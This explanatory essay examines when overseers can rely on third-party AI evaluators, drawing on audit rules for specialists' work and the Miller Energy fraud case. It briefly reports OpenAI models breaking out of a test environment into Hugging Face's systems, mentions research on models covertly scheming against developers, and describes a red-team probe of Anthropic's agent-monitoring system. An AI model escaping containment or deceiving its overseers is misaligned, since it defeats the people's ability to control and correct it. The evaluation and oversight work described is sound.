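# When overseers can rely on third-party AI evaluators

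## What it means to rely on an outside evaluator

A third-party AI evaluation is a test or review of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by people outside that company. An evaluator may measure whether a model can help someone write a working cyberattack, try to break its safeguards, or read the developer's records to learn whether staff followed the company's own safety rules. Overseers are the people who must base a decision on an evaluation that someone else carried out. They include regulators weighing a release, company boards, the developer's managers, and members of the public choosing whether to use the product.

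Suppose an overseer has an evaluator's report on a new model that is due for release next week. The evaluator tested the model for three weeks through an API (the interface other software uses to send it requests and receive answers). The evaluator found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, and so calls it acceptably safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar finding as a typical result of a short audit of a "frontier" system, the industry's term for the most capable models. The overseer did not watch the tests and does not have the model, but must decide within days whether to approve the release.

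Relying on an outside evaluator means acting on its findings without repeating the work behind them. Replication means doing the evaluation again, independently, to see whether the same result appears. Overseers of frontier AI almost always rely on evaluators rather than replicate their work, but they vary in how much they check first.

### Why overseers seldom replicate

Most overseers lack the access to evaluate an AI system themselves. Even among outside evaluators, Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most had only the access of an ordinary user, while a select few got a model early. Developers have reasons for limiting access that an overseer cannot simply dismiss. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as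 details of training and computing power. Anthropic therefore shows the material to chosen evaluators, who publish their conclusions and part of the evidence.

An overseer also has little time to repeat an evaluator's work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit takes a few weeks to a few months and a more thorough one takes months or longer, while a conclusion about a system that its developer keeps changing can become misleading within days or weeks. An overseer who spent months repeating the work might end up with a very good assessment of an outdated version of the system.

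Outside evaluators also need skilled people and money. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, and Brundage and colleagues add that most governments struggle to hire and keep such specialists. When the consulting firm Accenture agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models, each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

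An overseer can take part in an evaluation and still rely on outside evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several national AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that the Kenyan staff ran a model. It is unknown whether they could have repeated the exercise alone.

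### Four things to do with a report

An overseer can accept the report, examine its reasoning, repeat a sample of the work, or repeat all of it.

Accepting an evaluator's findings without checking them requires no work from the overseer, but it won't catch any errors. It makes sense where a mistake would do little harm, or where someone the overseer trusts has already checked the evaluator.

Examining the reasoning takes a careful reader and a few hours. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the test to the claim. In the cyberattack report, the evaluator tested for three weeks through an API and found nothing. The overseer wants to know whether the model is safe to release to millions of people, some of whom will have more than three weeks. Finding no evidence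 of a capability is weaker than showing that the model lacks it, and a reader can notice this without access to the model. But this method depends on disclosure, which is why *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, treats publication of an audit's scope and methods as critical. Close reading also won't expose invented or botched measurements if the argument built on them is sound.

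An overseer can test an evaluator's measurements by repeating a sample of them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do this with developers, rerunning some of their internal evaluations to confirm that staff ran them as described and did not publish only the flattering ones. If an evaluator reports 100 test results and five are wrong, an overseer who repeats ten at random has about a 42% chance of picking at least one of the five. Repeating thirty raises the chance to about 84%. Catching an error this way assumes that rerunning a wrong result exposes it, and that the evaluator could not guess which tests the overseer would pick. The calculation also leaves out anything the evaluator never tested.

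Full replication catches careless errors, chance results and fabrication throughout the work. It does not catch a bad method, because a second team that runs the same misleading test will get the same misleading answer. For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues therefore call for several teams with no shared dependencies, which is a stricter requirement than full replication.

### How much checking the stakes call for

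Reliance comes in degrees. Brundage and colleagues have tried to label these degrees with four "AI Assurance Levels," which differ mainly in how much the evaluator still takes on trust.

| Level | Length of the work | What the evaluator takes on trust | What the evaluator can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's own statements, largely at face value | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents |
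| 2, moderate | Months at least | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined |
| 3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Very little | Deliberate deception by a determined, well-funded company |

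In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only the lowest of the four levels achievable immediately. They expected the second to be achievable within months and judged the upper two not yet feasible. The overseer with the three-week report is therefore relying on an evaluator who relies on the developer. The report is independent in the sense that an outside evaluator signed it, but much of its content may still depend on the developer's unverified claims.

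How thorough an evaluation needs to be depends on what happens if its finding is wrong. A limited audit is enough for an office choosing a tool to summarise its minutes, but a government needs a much more thorough one to decide whether a company may let its strongest model work unsupervised on that model's successor. Brundage and colleagues weigh the burden of checking against the harm from an error, and want more checking where the company has strong reasons to cut corners. They concede that a very sceptical party would not rely on even the third level for a very high-stakes decision.

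### Who evaluates, who chooses, who pays, who reads

The evaluators are a small and mixed group. METR, a nonprofit, tests what frontier models can do and reviews developers' accounts of their own risks. OpenAI and Anthropic let it see models before release, according to Tech Policy Press. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which AI models covertly work against their developers. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. The US center does so under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Commercial firms have now joined them, including Accenture through Faculty, its specialist AI business. In a January report on the launch of Brundage's audit think tank, AVERI, Fortune (2026) wrote that he expected that accounting and testing firms or new startups could also do this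 work.

The company being evaluated usually chooses the evaluator. Government institutes also run tests, though they too have worked by agreement with the developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. Tech Policy Press says the US center is not independent of industry influence, however rigorous its security tests may be. OpenAI chose the four outside assessors with which it signed agreements in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it chose well. New laws in Illinois and the European Union require the use of outside evaluators.

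Nobody has settled who should pay for outside evaluation, as Anthropic acknowledges in its Accenture announcement. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than a hundred signatories, would bar evaluators from taking payment that depends on their findings and from having any other significant business with the company they evaluate. An overseer would want to ask about other business when the evaluator is a firm like Accenture, which makes its money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI.

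Charitable funding has critics too. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the Forum's member organisations have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move back and forth. He also argues that an evaluator who wants to return for the next model has a reason to be lenient about this one, an incentive that rules about fees would not remove. He seems right about the incentive, but this does not establish that any particular evaluator has given way to it. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics object to some evaluators' closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

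The public usually sees less than the company does. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Under a plan for US federal testing, outsiders would see even less. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the government will reveal neither the criteria nor the evaluators, so nobody outside can examine the reasoning.

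An overseer who assumes that somebody else is acting on an evaluator's findings has little public evidence for it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Harvard, reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. It counted only responses that a company had documented and tied to the finding, so a fix the company didn't publicize would have counted as no response.

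### Three questions to put to any evaluation

An overseer who relies on an outside evaluator is trusting that it can do the work at hand. Skill in one field does not carry over to another. A team that is excellent at probing software for weaknesses may be unable to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

How freely an evaluator can report what it finds depends partly on fees, job prospects, future access and the developer's power to cut passages from the report.

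Developers talk less about whether an evaluator's finding covers the decision an overseer has to make. Anthropic lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, but an evaluator can have both and still answer a different question from the overseer's. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise much earlier, while the company uses the model internally. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Apollo Research, no test of a final version could have caught the problem. Even a fully accurate report on the released model might have been useless to anyone worried about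 what happened inside the company.

Financial auditors ask much the same questions, in a more formal shape, before they use a specialist's work.

### Access without evidence, and the developer's word alone

The industry's main answer in 2026 has been embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get access close to that of an employee. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how anyone can ensure that the results of such access are useful. Access lets an evaluator investigate, but it does not show that the evaluator looked in the right place, used a method that worked, or could publish the findings.

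Early experience partly supports this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Adan and colleagues similarly conclude from African evaluation projects that teams that designed the tests but did not control the computers, funding and model access never achieved more than partial independence.

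The objection is a reason not to treat access as a credential, but it does not weaken the case for access itself. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. A tester with only API access could not have looked for them.

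In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim treats refusing to rely on any outside evaluation because of these doubts as a failure on a par with trusting evaluations blindly, since it discards imperfect but useful evidence. The overseer must still make a decision, and without outside evaluation must base it mostly on the developer's account of itself. That account has some value because the developer knows its own system best, but NTIA judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, partly because organisations may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would.

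A dispute in June 2026 shows what can happen when there is no evaluator whom both sides accept. The US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its model Fable 5 within days of launch. Anthropic denied that the technique in question was dangerous and objected that officials had shown it almost none of their evidence. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece, declined to take a side, arguing that there was no neutral way to settle the matter.

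## The audit rules for using a specialist's work

An auditor who signs an opinion on an oil company's accounts has to be satisfied with the value of its reserves, but few auditors can estimate how much oil is in a field. They have the same difficulty with pension obligations, the cost of cleaning up polluted land and many points of law. So they use specialists, who are people or firms skilled in something other than accounting or auditing. The auditor is then in much the same position as an overseer with an evaluator's report, because the audit opinion depends partly on work the auditor could not have done.

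In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, has three standards on using a specialist's work. Many other countries use ISA 620, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), together with a code from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). The international texts call a specialist an "expert."

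The two sets of rules describe much the same procedure. The auditor assesses the specialist's competence and objectivity, agrees on the work in writing, tests the data the specialist used, and evaluates the assumptions and methods. The auditor then checks the report for restrictions, compares it with other evidence, and decides whether to use it.

### Three positions a specialist can hold

How much the auditor has to check depends on whom the specialist works for. A company's specialist, such as an oil producer's staff engineer or an actuary the company hires, helps prepare the accounts. An auditor's specialist helps examine them, either as an employee of the audit firm ("auditor-employed") or as an outside contractor ("auditor-engaged").

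The US rules used to give auditors the same duties toward a company's specialist as toward an outside specialist they had engaged themselves. The PCAOB ended this in *Amendments to Auditing Standards for Auditor's Use of the Work of Specialists* (2018) because it considered the two roles fundamentally different. For fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2020, each type of specialist has its own rule. Appendix A of the PCAOB's *AS 1105* covers the company's specialist, Appendix C of *AS 1201* covers a specialist the auditor employs, and *AS 1210* covers an outside specialist the auditor engages.

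| | Company's specialist | Auditor-employed specialist | Auditor-engaged specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule | AS 1105, Appendix A | AS 1201, Appendix C | AS 1210 |
| Role | Helps the company prepare its accounts | Helps the auditor obtain and weigh evidence | Helps the auditor obtain and weigh evidence |
| Ties to the company | The auditor assesses how far the company can sway the specialist's judgement | The specialist must be independent of the company | The auditor assesses objectivity and checks more where it is weak |
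| The work itself | The auditor tests the company's data and evaluates assumptions and methods | The auditor supervises the specialist and reviews the work | The auditor agrees the work with the specialist and reviews the report |

According to the PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025), an auditor can rely on the work of a company's specialist only after examining the inputs and how the specialist used them. The auditor does not have to redo the work or check that it meets every technical rule of the specialist's field. If the auditor uses its own specialist, that specialist can do some of the examination, which may include testing the company's assumptions. The auditor must then review how well the specialist did it.

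When a developer picks and pays an AI evaluator and publishes the evaluator's report to support its own safety claims, the evaluator looks more like a company's specialist than an auditor's. *Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025), a set of IESBA staff answers to common questions about international ethics rules, treats the work of a company's specialist as similar to any other information from the company. An expert whom the auditor engages remains the auditor's expert even when the company pays the fee, although the auditor should consider whether the fee gives the company undue influence.

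### Competence for the question asked

Competence is the knowledge, skill and experience that the particular question requires. IAASB (2026) distinguishes it from capability, which is the expert's ability to use that competence in the circumstances of the job. Capability can depend on time, resources or location. METR and Redwood Research may have been fully competent to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but they had six days at OpenAI without access to the model, which limited their capability.

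US auditors look at the specialist's licence or certification, experience in the type of work, and standing in the field. The ethics code, as amended by IESBA's *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert*, adds other factors, including published disciplinary actions and whether the expert can explain the inputs, assumptions and methods behind the work. An audit firm that engages one expert for several clients has to reassess the expert for each one. The partner in charge of a US audit also cannot rely only on the firm's list of approved specialists.

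AI evaluation has few of the credentials that these rules rely on, such as licences and long-established professional bodies. For new fields in general, IESBA suggests looking at the expert's experience in a similar or established field that gives a reasonable basis for the new work. Years of testing banks' networks for security holes would count toward evaluating a model's hacking ability. It is harder to name an established field that prepares someone to judge whether a model is scheming.

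### Objectivity, and how to ask about it

Objectivity is freedom from interests, relationships and pressures that could bias the specialist's findings. The PCAOB describes it as the ability to exercise impartial judgement on every issue the specialist's work covers. Impartiality on every issue matters because a specialist can be neutral on most questions but have a stake in one of them.

ISA 620 requires an auditor to ask an outside expert about interests and relationships that might threaten the expert's objectivity. The PCAOB suggests checking sources such as contracts between the specialist and the company, questionnaires, and the specialist's own written statements. IESBA goes much further, requiring the auditor of a "public interest entity," a class that includes listed companies, to obtain written answers on fifteen matters. These include shareholdings, loans, close business relationships,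 earlier work for the company, dependence on its fees, gifts, litigation, past jobs there, and public statements in which the expert or the expert's employer advocated for the company. Many of the questions also cover the expert's immediate family, and everyone on the expert's team who does the work must answer them. For other audits, only three matters are compulsory: financial interests, conflicts of interest, and previous or current engagements.

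The auditor need not verify the answers but must look further if something seems wrong. This is a weakness, because a specialist who lies competently will probably pass. IESBA's purpose in asking for writing is more modest than catching lies. Outside experts are unlikely to have a system for tracking such ties, and a written request should make them answer more carefully and reduce misunderstanding.

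IESBA allows the expert to begin work before the auditor has finished these checks, because deadlines sometimes leave no choice. It also warns that an auditor who discovers a problem after much of the work is done may feel pressure to overlook it. An overseer with a model launch due next week could face the same pressure.

### An agreement about who does what

Before an auditor's specialist starts work, the PCAOB requires the two to have a documented understanding of the specialist's objectives, the nature of the work and the report that the specialist will deliver. The understanding must also cover who is responsible for testing the company's data, evaluating the assumptions and evaluating the methods. The auditor needs to know whether the specialist is checking the company's estimate or producing a separate one.

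ISA 620 calls for similar terms, in writing "when appropriate." A written agreement makes more sense when the subject is complex, the work matters a lot to the audit or the auditor has not used this expert before. All three would usually be true of an evaluation of a frontier AI model. A written agreement can also prevent the engineer and the auditor from each assuming that the other has checked the company's figures.

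An auditor makes no such agreement with a company's specialist, because the company decides what work the specialist does. The auditor can read the company's contract with the specialist to learn what the company asked for.

### Data, assumptions and methods

US auditors who use the work of a company's specialist must test whether the data the company supplied is accurate and complete, because a sound calculation on false data gives a false result, and checking the calculation will not reveal the error. If the specialist also used data from outside the company, the auditor evaluates whether it is relevant and reliable. These requirements apply to non-financial data too. For example, an actuary's pension estimate depends on the list of employees and their ages, and an estimate of mineral reserves depends on geological measurements. PCAOB inspectors have found auditors who tested the financial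 figures but not such data.

Assumptions, unlike data, can't be looked up. The PCAOB asks auditors to judge whether the significant ones are reasonable by comparing them with what practitioners in the field generally accept, current market prices, the company's past experience, and assumptions elsewhere in the same accounts. Assumptions that management gave the specialist need separate attention. If an engineer values a mine on the assumption that the company will dig it out within ten years, the auditor has to ask whether the company intends to do so and can afford to, which the engineer's skill doesn't help establish.

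The auditor then evaluates whether the specialist's method suits the purpose. This step is the hardest for an outsider, and the auditor is most likely to need another specialist here.

All three checks apply fairly easily to AI evaluation. The data include the model version and the records the developer supplied. One assumption is that three weeks of testing can stand in for months of effort by a determined attacker. The method is the test itself.

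### The report's restrictions, and the rest of the evidence

A scope limitation is anything relevant that the evaluator did not examine, was not allowed to examine, or assumed to be true. Auditors generally use the term more narrowly, to mean a restriction that stops them from getting the evidence they need for their own opinion. A specialist's report may present the same problem as a restriction, a disclaimer or a stated limit on the work, often in a paragraph near the end. For example, the specialist may have taken the company's maps as correct, visited only one of five sites, or written the report for management's use only.

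A report with a restriction of this kind can still be useful, but the auditor has to work out which part of the conclusion the restriction affects. The US rules list a limitation that affects the auditor's use of the report among the situations in which more work is ordinarily necessary. The auditor can do that work or ask an auditor's specialist to do it.

The auditor next compares the report with other evidence. Here the auditor often has an advantage over the specialist, having read the board's minutes, the sales records and the correspondence with regulators. The PCAOB treats information that contradicts management as audit evidence, just as it does information that supports management. If the specialist estimates that a factory has twenty years of useful life left but the board has been discussing its closure, the auditor has to resolve the conflict before using the figure.

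### How much checking is enough

The effort expected of an auditor varies from report to report. For a company's specialist, the PCAOB calls for more persuasive evidence when there is a higher risk that the item is materially wrong (wrong enough to matter to someone using the accounts), when the specialist's work carries more weight in the auditor's conclusion, when the specialist is less skilled, or when the company has more power to influence the specialist.

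The PCAOB's 2025 guidance includes an example in which an oil company employs an experienced reserve engineer who reports to the chief financial officer and whose pay depends substantially on company earnings. The risk of error is high and the engineer's estimate matters a great deal, so the auditor needs more persuasive evidence and must concentrate on the data, assumptions and methods that most affect the result. In another example, a manufacturer hires an actuary to calculate its pension obligation. The risk of error and the importance of the estimate are again high, but the actuary has extensive experience, works for a well-regarded firm and has no other relationship with the manufacturer. The auditor must still evaluate the actuary's work, but it requires less attention than the work of a less capable or less independent actuary.

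A property appraisal that supports one very large loan deserves more scrutiny than one in a sample from a portfolio of small, low-risk loans, even if the same appraiser wrote both, because the audit depends more on the first.

The auditor can also use the reason for a doubt to decide what to examine. If the concern is the engineer's bonus, the auditor should examine the assumptions that would raise earnings and can worry less about the others. Collecting more evidence of the same kind, such as repeated statements from a company's managers that their data is correct, doesn't resolve the doubt, because under the PCAOB's rules a larger quantity of evidence cannot compensate for poor quality.

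### When the specialist has a conflict of interest

Both sets of rules exclude a specialist who lacks the skill for the job. They differ on a skilled specialist who has ties to the company.

The PCAOB treats objectivity as a matter of degree. If a relationship affects an auditor-engaged specialist's objectivity, the auditor must either engage someone else or perform additional procedures on the data, assumptions and methods. The less objective the specialist, the more evidence the auditor needs from those procedures. If objectivity is low, the auditor applies the same checks as for a company's specialist. This fits the rest of the US rules. Auditors regularly use the work of companies' own employees after testing it, so it would be odd to reject an outsider's work when the outsider has weaker ties to the company.

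IESBA forbids auditors to use an external expert's work if the expert lacks the necessary competence or capabilities, if threats to the expert's objectivity remain above an acceptable level, or if the auditor cannot determine whether the expert meets these requirements. The last condition applies whenever an expert refuses to supply the required information, even if the law forbids disclosure.

IESBA narrows this difference by letting the auditor try to resolve the conflict. The expert might sell shares, end a business relationship or take a conflicted colleague off the team, or the auditor might bring in someone else to evaluate the work. IESBA (2025) explains that it added these remedies after commenters on the draft asked for them. It saw no equivalent remedy for missing competence.

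IESBA set a firm limit mainly because of the danger of over-reliance. An accountant who relies on an unsuitable expert calls their own integrity, objectivity and professional care into question, so IESBA treats the ban as a rule about the accountant's conduct. It did not require outside experts to meet auditors' own independence rules, which it thought would be burdensome and unenforceable.

Critics replied that the inquiries were too onerous and might make it harder for small audit firms to find experts. Some asked for a grace period in sustainability work, where experts are scarce. According to *Using the Work of an External Expert*, a summary from Hong Kong's accountancy institute (HKICPA), IESBA refused because letting accountants use unsuitable experts in a new field would be against the public interest. AI evaluation has the same shortage of experts, so the same request will surely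 come up there.

The ban has an awkward consequence because it does not cover the company's own specialists. An auditor may test and use an estimate from the company's salaried engineer but must discard one from an outside engineer whose conflict of interest cannot be resolved. IESBA could fairly answer that auditors know to distrust the salaried engineer, whereas they hired the outside engineer as a check, and a compromised check does more harm when everyone assumes it is sound.

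The choice between the two approaches seems to depend on whether the extra procedures are possible. Where an auditor can test the data and bring in a second opinion, the US rule preserves useful evidence at little risk. An overseer of AI often has neither the model nor the developer's records, and the ban is safer when that makes the extra procedures impossible.

### The January 2026 amendments to ISA 620

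ISA 620 used to only imply that auditors should not use an expert who failed the required evaluation of competence, capabilities and objectivity. In January 2026 the IAASB published amendments with a new paragraph, 9A, which explicitly forbids using such an expert. The board had first proposed only explanatory material. Several commenters, including an international group of audit regulators, argued that an explicit rule would make practice more consistent, and the board agreed (IAASB, 2026). All sixteen members voted for the amendments.

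The new paragraph, 9A, covers both the audit firm's own experts and outside experts, and it allows safeguards against threats to objectivity. It is slightly narrower than the ethics code because it applies only when the auditor concludes that the expert does not meet the requirements, while the code also applies when the auditor cannot tell. The IAASB decided against making experts provide written disclosures because not every country's ethics rules require them.

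For audits, the amendments take effect for financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, the same date as the ethics code's provisions. If a company's financial year is the calendar year, they will first apply to the audit of its 2027 accounts. The IAASB added a matching ban to its standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of historical financial information, so an accounting firm that used that standard to report on an AI developer's safety claims would also have to follow the ban.

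### Whose opinion it is, and what happens when evidence is missing

The auditor remains responsible for the audit opinion. The PCAOB assigns this responsibility to the engagement partner, who leads the audit, and help from others does not reduce it. ISA 620 likewise makes the auditor solely responsible for the opinion, whatever an expert contributed. Regulators pursued the auditors of Miller Energy and Sino-Forest on this basis, although both audits relied on specialists. The rule gives auditors a reason to carry out all the earlier checks, because they cannot blame the specialist afterwards.

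Sometimes the auditor cannot get the evidence, for example because the company refuses to hand over records or a fire has destroyed them. The rules on audit reports, AS 3105 in the United States and ISA 705 internationally, then forbid the auditor from giving a "clean" opinion, which states that the accounts are fair in all material respects.

A qualified opinion states that the accounts are fair except for a named matter. Auditors should give one when the missing evidence could hide a material error but the possible damage is confined. If the possible effects are both material and pervasive, the auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion, declining to give any opinion on the accounts. When the company itself imposes a restriction that significantly limits the audit, the US standard ordinarily calls for a disclaimer. An auditor who qualifies or disclaims an opinion for lack of evidence is not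 accusing the company of misstating anything. If the auditor has the evidence and it shows that the accounts are thoroughly wrong, the auditor gives an adverse opinion.

An auditor therefore cannot treat missing evidence as grounds for a pass. An AI evaluator does something close to that if they ask for a developer's internal test records, do not get them, and call the model acceptably safe because the remaining tests found no problems.

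### What a non-specialist can check

One objection to these rules is that an auditor who could judge an engineer's work would not need the engineer. The PCAOB partly agrees, since specialists' work is highly technical and the auditor may lack both full access to it and the skill to follow it.

But most of the procedure requires no engineering knowledge. Anyone can confirm a licence, look for disciplinary records, and ask how many similar jobs the specialist has done. Finding out who pays the specialist and who else does business with the company takes persistence but no technical training. An auditor can compare the report with the agreement to see whether the specialist did the promised work, trace figures back to original records, redo the arithmetic, and read the limitations. Auditors are also trained to compare the report with other evidence, and they often know more of that evidence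 than the specialist does.

The objection is strongest against the evaluation of methods and assumptions. An auditor can still ask for an explanation and see whether it makes sense, and IESBA treats an accountant's inability to understand and explain an expert's findings as a threat in itself. Its suggested safeguards include consulting someone with the necessary expertise or having another expert redo the work. The auditor cannot judge the second expert either, but a layperson can see when two experts disagree and ask each of them why. As with full replication, this check will miss a mistaken method that both experts share, which leaves a gap in any field whose methods are unproven.

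### One estimate, step by step

Suppose a listed waste company will close a landfill next year and has recorded $20.4 million as the cost of covering it. Its auditor wants an outside engineer to make a separate estimate.

The first candidate has a licence and thirty years of experience, nearly all of it in road building. The auditor instead chooses an engineer who has estimated the cost of twenty landfill closures. He discloses in writing that his firm earned $60,000 from the waste company two years ago for sampling soil at a different site. That was less than 1% of his firm's revenue for the year, the contract is over, and he will not use the soil results. The auditor records the relationship and accepts him.

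They agree in writing that the engineer will choose the method and the price per hectare, that the auditor will test the company's site data, and that the report will list every assumption.

The company gives the area as 34 hectares. The auditor checks this against the operating permit and a recent aerial survey, and both show 40. The company had used a figure from before the last extension. At the engineer's price of $600,000 a hectare, the cover for 40 hectares will cost $24 million.

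The auditor cannot derive that price but can compare it with the $630,000 a hectare the company paid to cover another landfill last year. The engineer attributes the difference to an access road, and the auditor finds the road in the contract. The engineer also explains that his method, which multiplies area by a standard price, suits this site because it is flat, and the auditor confirms from the survey that it is.

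The engineer states on the last page of his report that he did not examine groundwater and assumed it was clean. The auditor remembers a line in the board's minutes about a letter from the state regulator, asks for the letter, and learns that one monitoring well has shown contamination. This conflicts with the report, so the auditor asks the engineer to extend his work. The engineer uses the well data to estimate another $5 million for treatment.

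The auditor accepts the revised estimate of $29 million and asks the company to correct its accounts. If the company does, and the rest of the audit is in order, the auditor issues a clean opinion. If the company had refused to release the well data, the auditor could not have known whether the treatment would cost nothing or many times $5 million. The auditor would then have issued a qualified opinion because of the landfill, or disclaimed an opinion if the refusal had put the accounts as a whole in doubt.

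## Miller Energy and Sino-Forest: two audits that relied on specialists

Real auditors are not always as careful as the hypothetical one in the landfill example. Miller Energy, an oil and gas company in Tennessee, and Sino-Forest, a timber company listed in Toronto, both hired outside specialists to value their most important assets. Both received clean opinions from their auditors on accounts that regulators later called fraudulent. The specialists had stated in their reports what their figures did not cover, and the auditors had those reports.

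### From $4 million to $480 million

In December 2009 Miller Energy bought Alaskan oil and gas properties out of another company's bankruptcy. It paid $2.25 million in cash and took on liabilities it valued at about $2 million. In March 2010 it reported the properties at $480 million, more than a hundred times that total, and booked a one-off gain of $277 million. Its share price rose from 61 cents on the day of the purchase to $6.60 at the end of March.

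These details are allegations from the *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015), in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Miller, two of its officers and its first audit partner. The case ended in settlements in 2016, when Miller was already bankrupt. A database at NYU Law lists the penalties and repayments as $5,419,800. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Miller Energy Resources, Inc., et al*, the agency had collected only about $982,000 by September 2022.

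The $480 million figure could have been correct despite Miller's low purchase price. US accounting rules required the company to record the properties at "fair value," the price they would bring in an orderly sale. A bankrupt seller may have to accept less, and the rules require the buyer to record the difference as a gain.

Starting in December 2008, the previous owner and a leading financial adviser had offered the properties to 40 potential buyers and received no bids. An auction in July 2009 produced offers of $8 million and $7 million, but neither bidder completed the purchase. The bankruptcy court then let the owner abandon the properties. It is hard to believe that the owner, the adviser and all the potential buyers had overlooked several hundred million dollars in value.

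### What the petroleum engineers measured

Miller's chief financial officer, Paul Boyd, took $368 million of the value from a reserve report. Petroleum engineers write such reports to estimate how much oil and gas a company can expect to recover, and companies often use them for supplementary disclosures to investors. The engineers calculated a figure called PV-10. They forecast the revenue and costs for each year, before income tax, and discounted the difference at 10% a year:

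PV-10 = sum over all years *t* of (revenue in year *t* − costs in year *t*) ÷ 1.10^*t*

At that rate, $100 million that the company expects to receive in ten years counts as about $38.6 million today. Using one rate for every company lets investors compare them, but a buyer would choose a rate that reflects the risk of the particular field. A buyer would also subtract income tax and the eventual cost of retiring the wells and equipment, some of which the report left out.

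Boyd also overvalued uncertain reserves. Engineers sort reserves into proved, probable and possible, according to how likely the company is to recover them, but Boyd added up all three at full value. If a field has a 10% chance of yielding $100 million and otherwise yields nothing, its expected value is $10 million, but Boyd would have recorded $100 million (before discounting).

The engineers had warned against this use of their work, writing on page three of their report that their values "should not be construed as our estimate of fair market value." They believed Miller wanted the report for the company's supplementary disclosures, and their two-page engagement letter did not mention fair value. Boyd never spoke to them about the report. In its next annual report, Miller told investors that PV-10 did not purport to present fair value, but also used PV-10 as the fair value of the Alaskan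 properties.

The engineers also depended on cost figures from David Hall, who ran Miller's Alaskan operations. Hall had first approached the firm that wrote the reserve reports for the two previous owners. That firm refused to assign any value to Redoubt Shoal, an offshore field, because it expected the field's costs to exceed its revenue. It told Hall it would not sign a report that made a probably worthless field look valuable. Miller then hired another firm, which attributed $291 million of the $368 million to Redoubt Shoal.

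According to the SEC, Hall's own documents listed the cost of drilling a new well at Redoubt as about $13 million, but he told the new engineers to use $4.6 million. He gave them a monthly operating cost of $399,000 for the field, although the seller had been spending more than $600,000 and Miller's internal estimates were above $800,000. The report implied operating costs of $4 per barrel across all the properties, while the previous owner had spent $32.50 per barrel in 2008 and $55.42 in the first half of 2009.

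### An insurance study with a new title

Boyd recorded another $110 million for equipment, such as pipelines and production facilities. Miller's staff asked an insurance broker for replacement costs, but the broker said it could not provide them. A consulting firm offered to estimate them in two to three weeks for $15,000 to $18,000. Boyd did not want to wait. One person on a call with him remembered him saying that "a professional had to sign off on it."

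Miller already had a 2008 "Loss Estimates Study" from the broker, about possible losses from events such as fires. Hall gave a subordinate edits that retitled it "Asset replacement cost study" and removed the broker's methods and analysis. The only numbers left were asset values that Miller and the earlier owners had given the broker. Two of the broker's employees confirmed that nobody there had checked these values. Miller gave the altered study to its auditor.

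Even adding a genuine replacement cost for the equipment would have counted its value twice, because the $368 million already included income from oil that Miller could not have sold without it. The SEC concluded that the two valuations together overstated the properties by more than $400 million.

### What Miller's auditors checked

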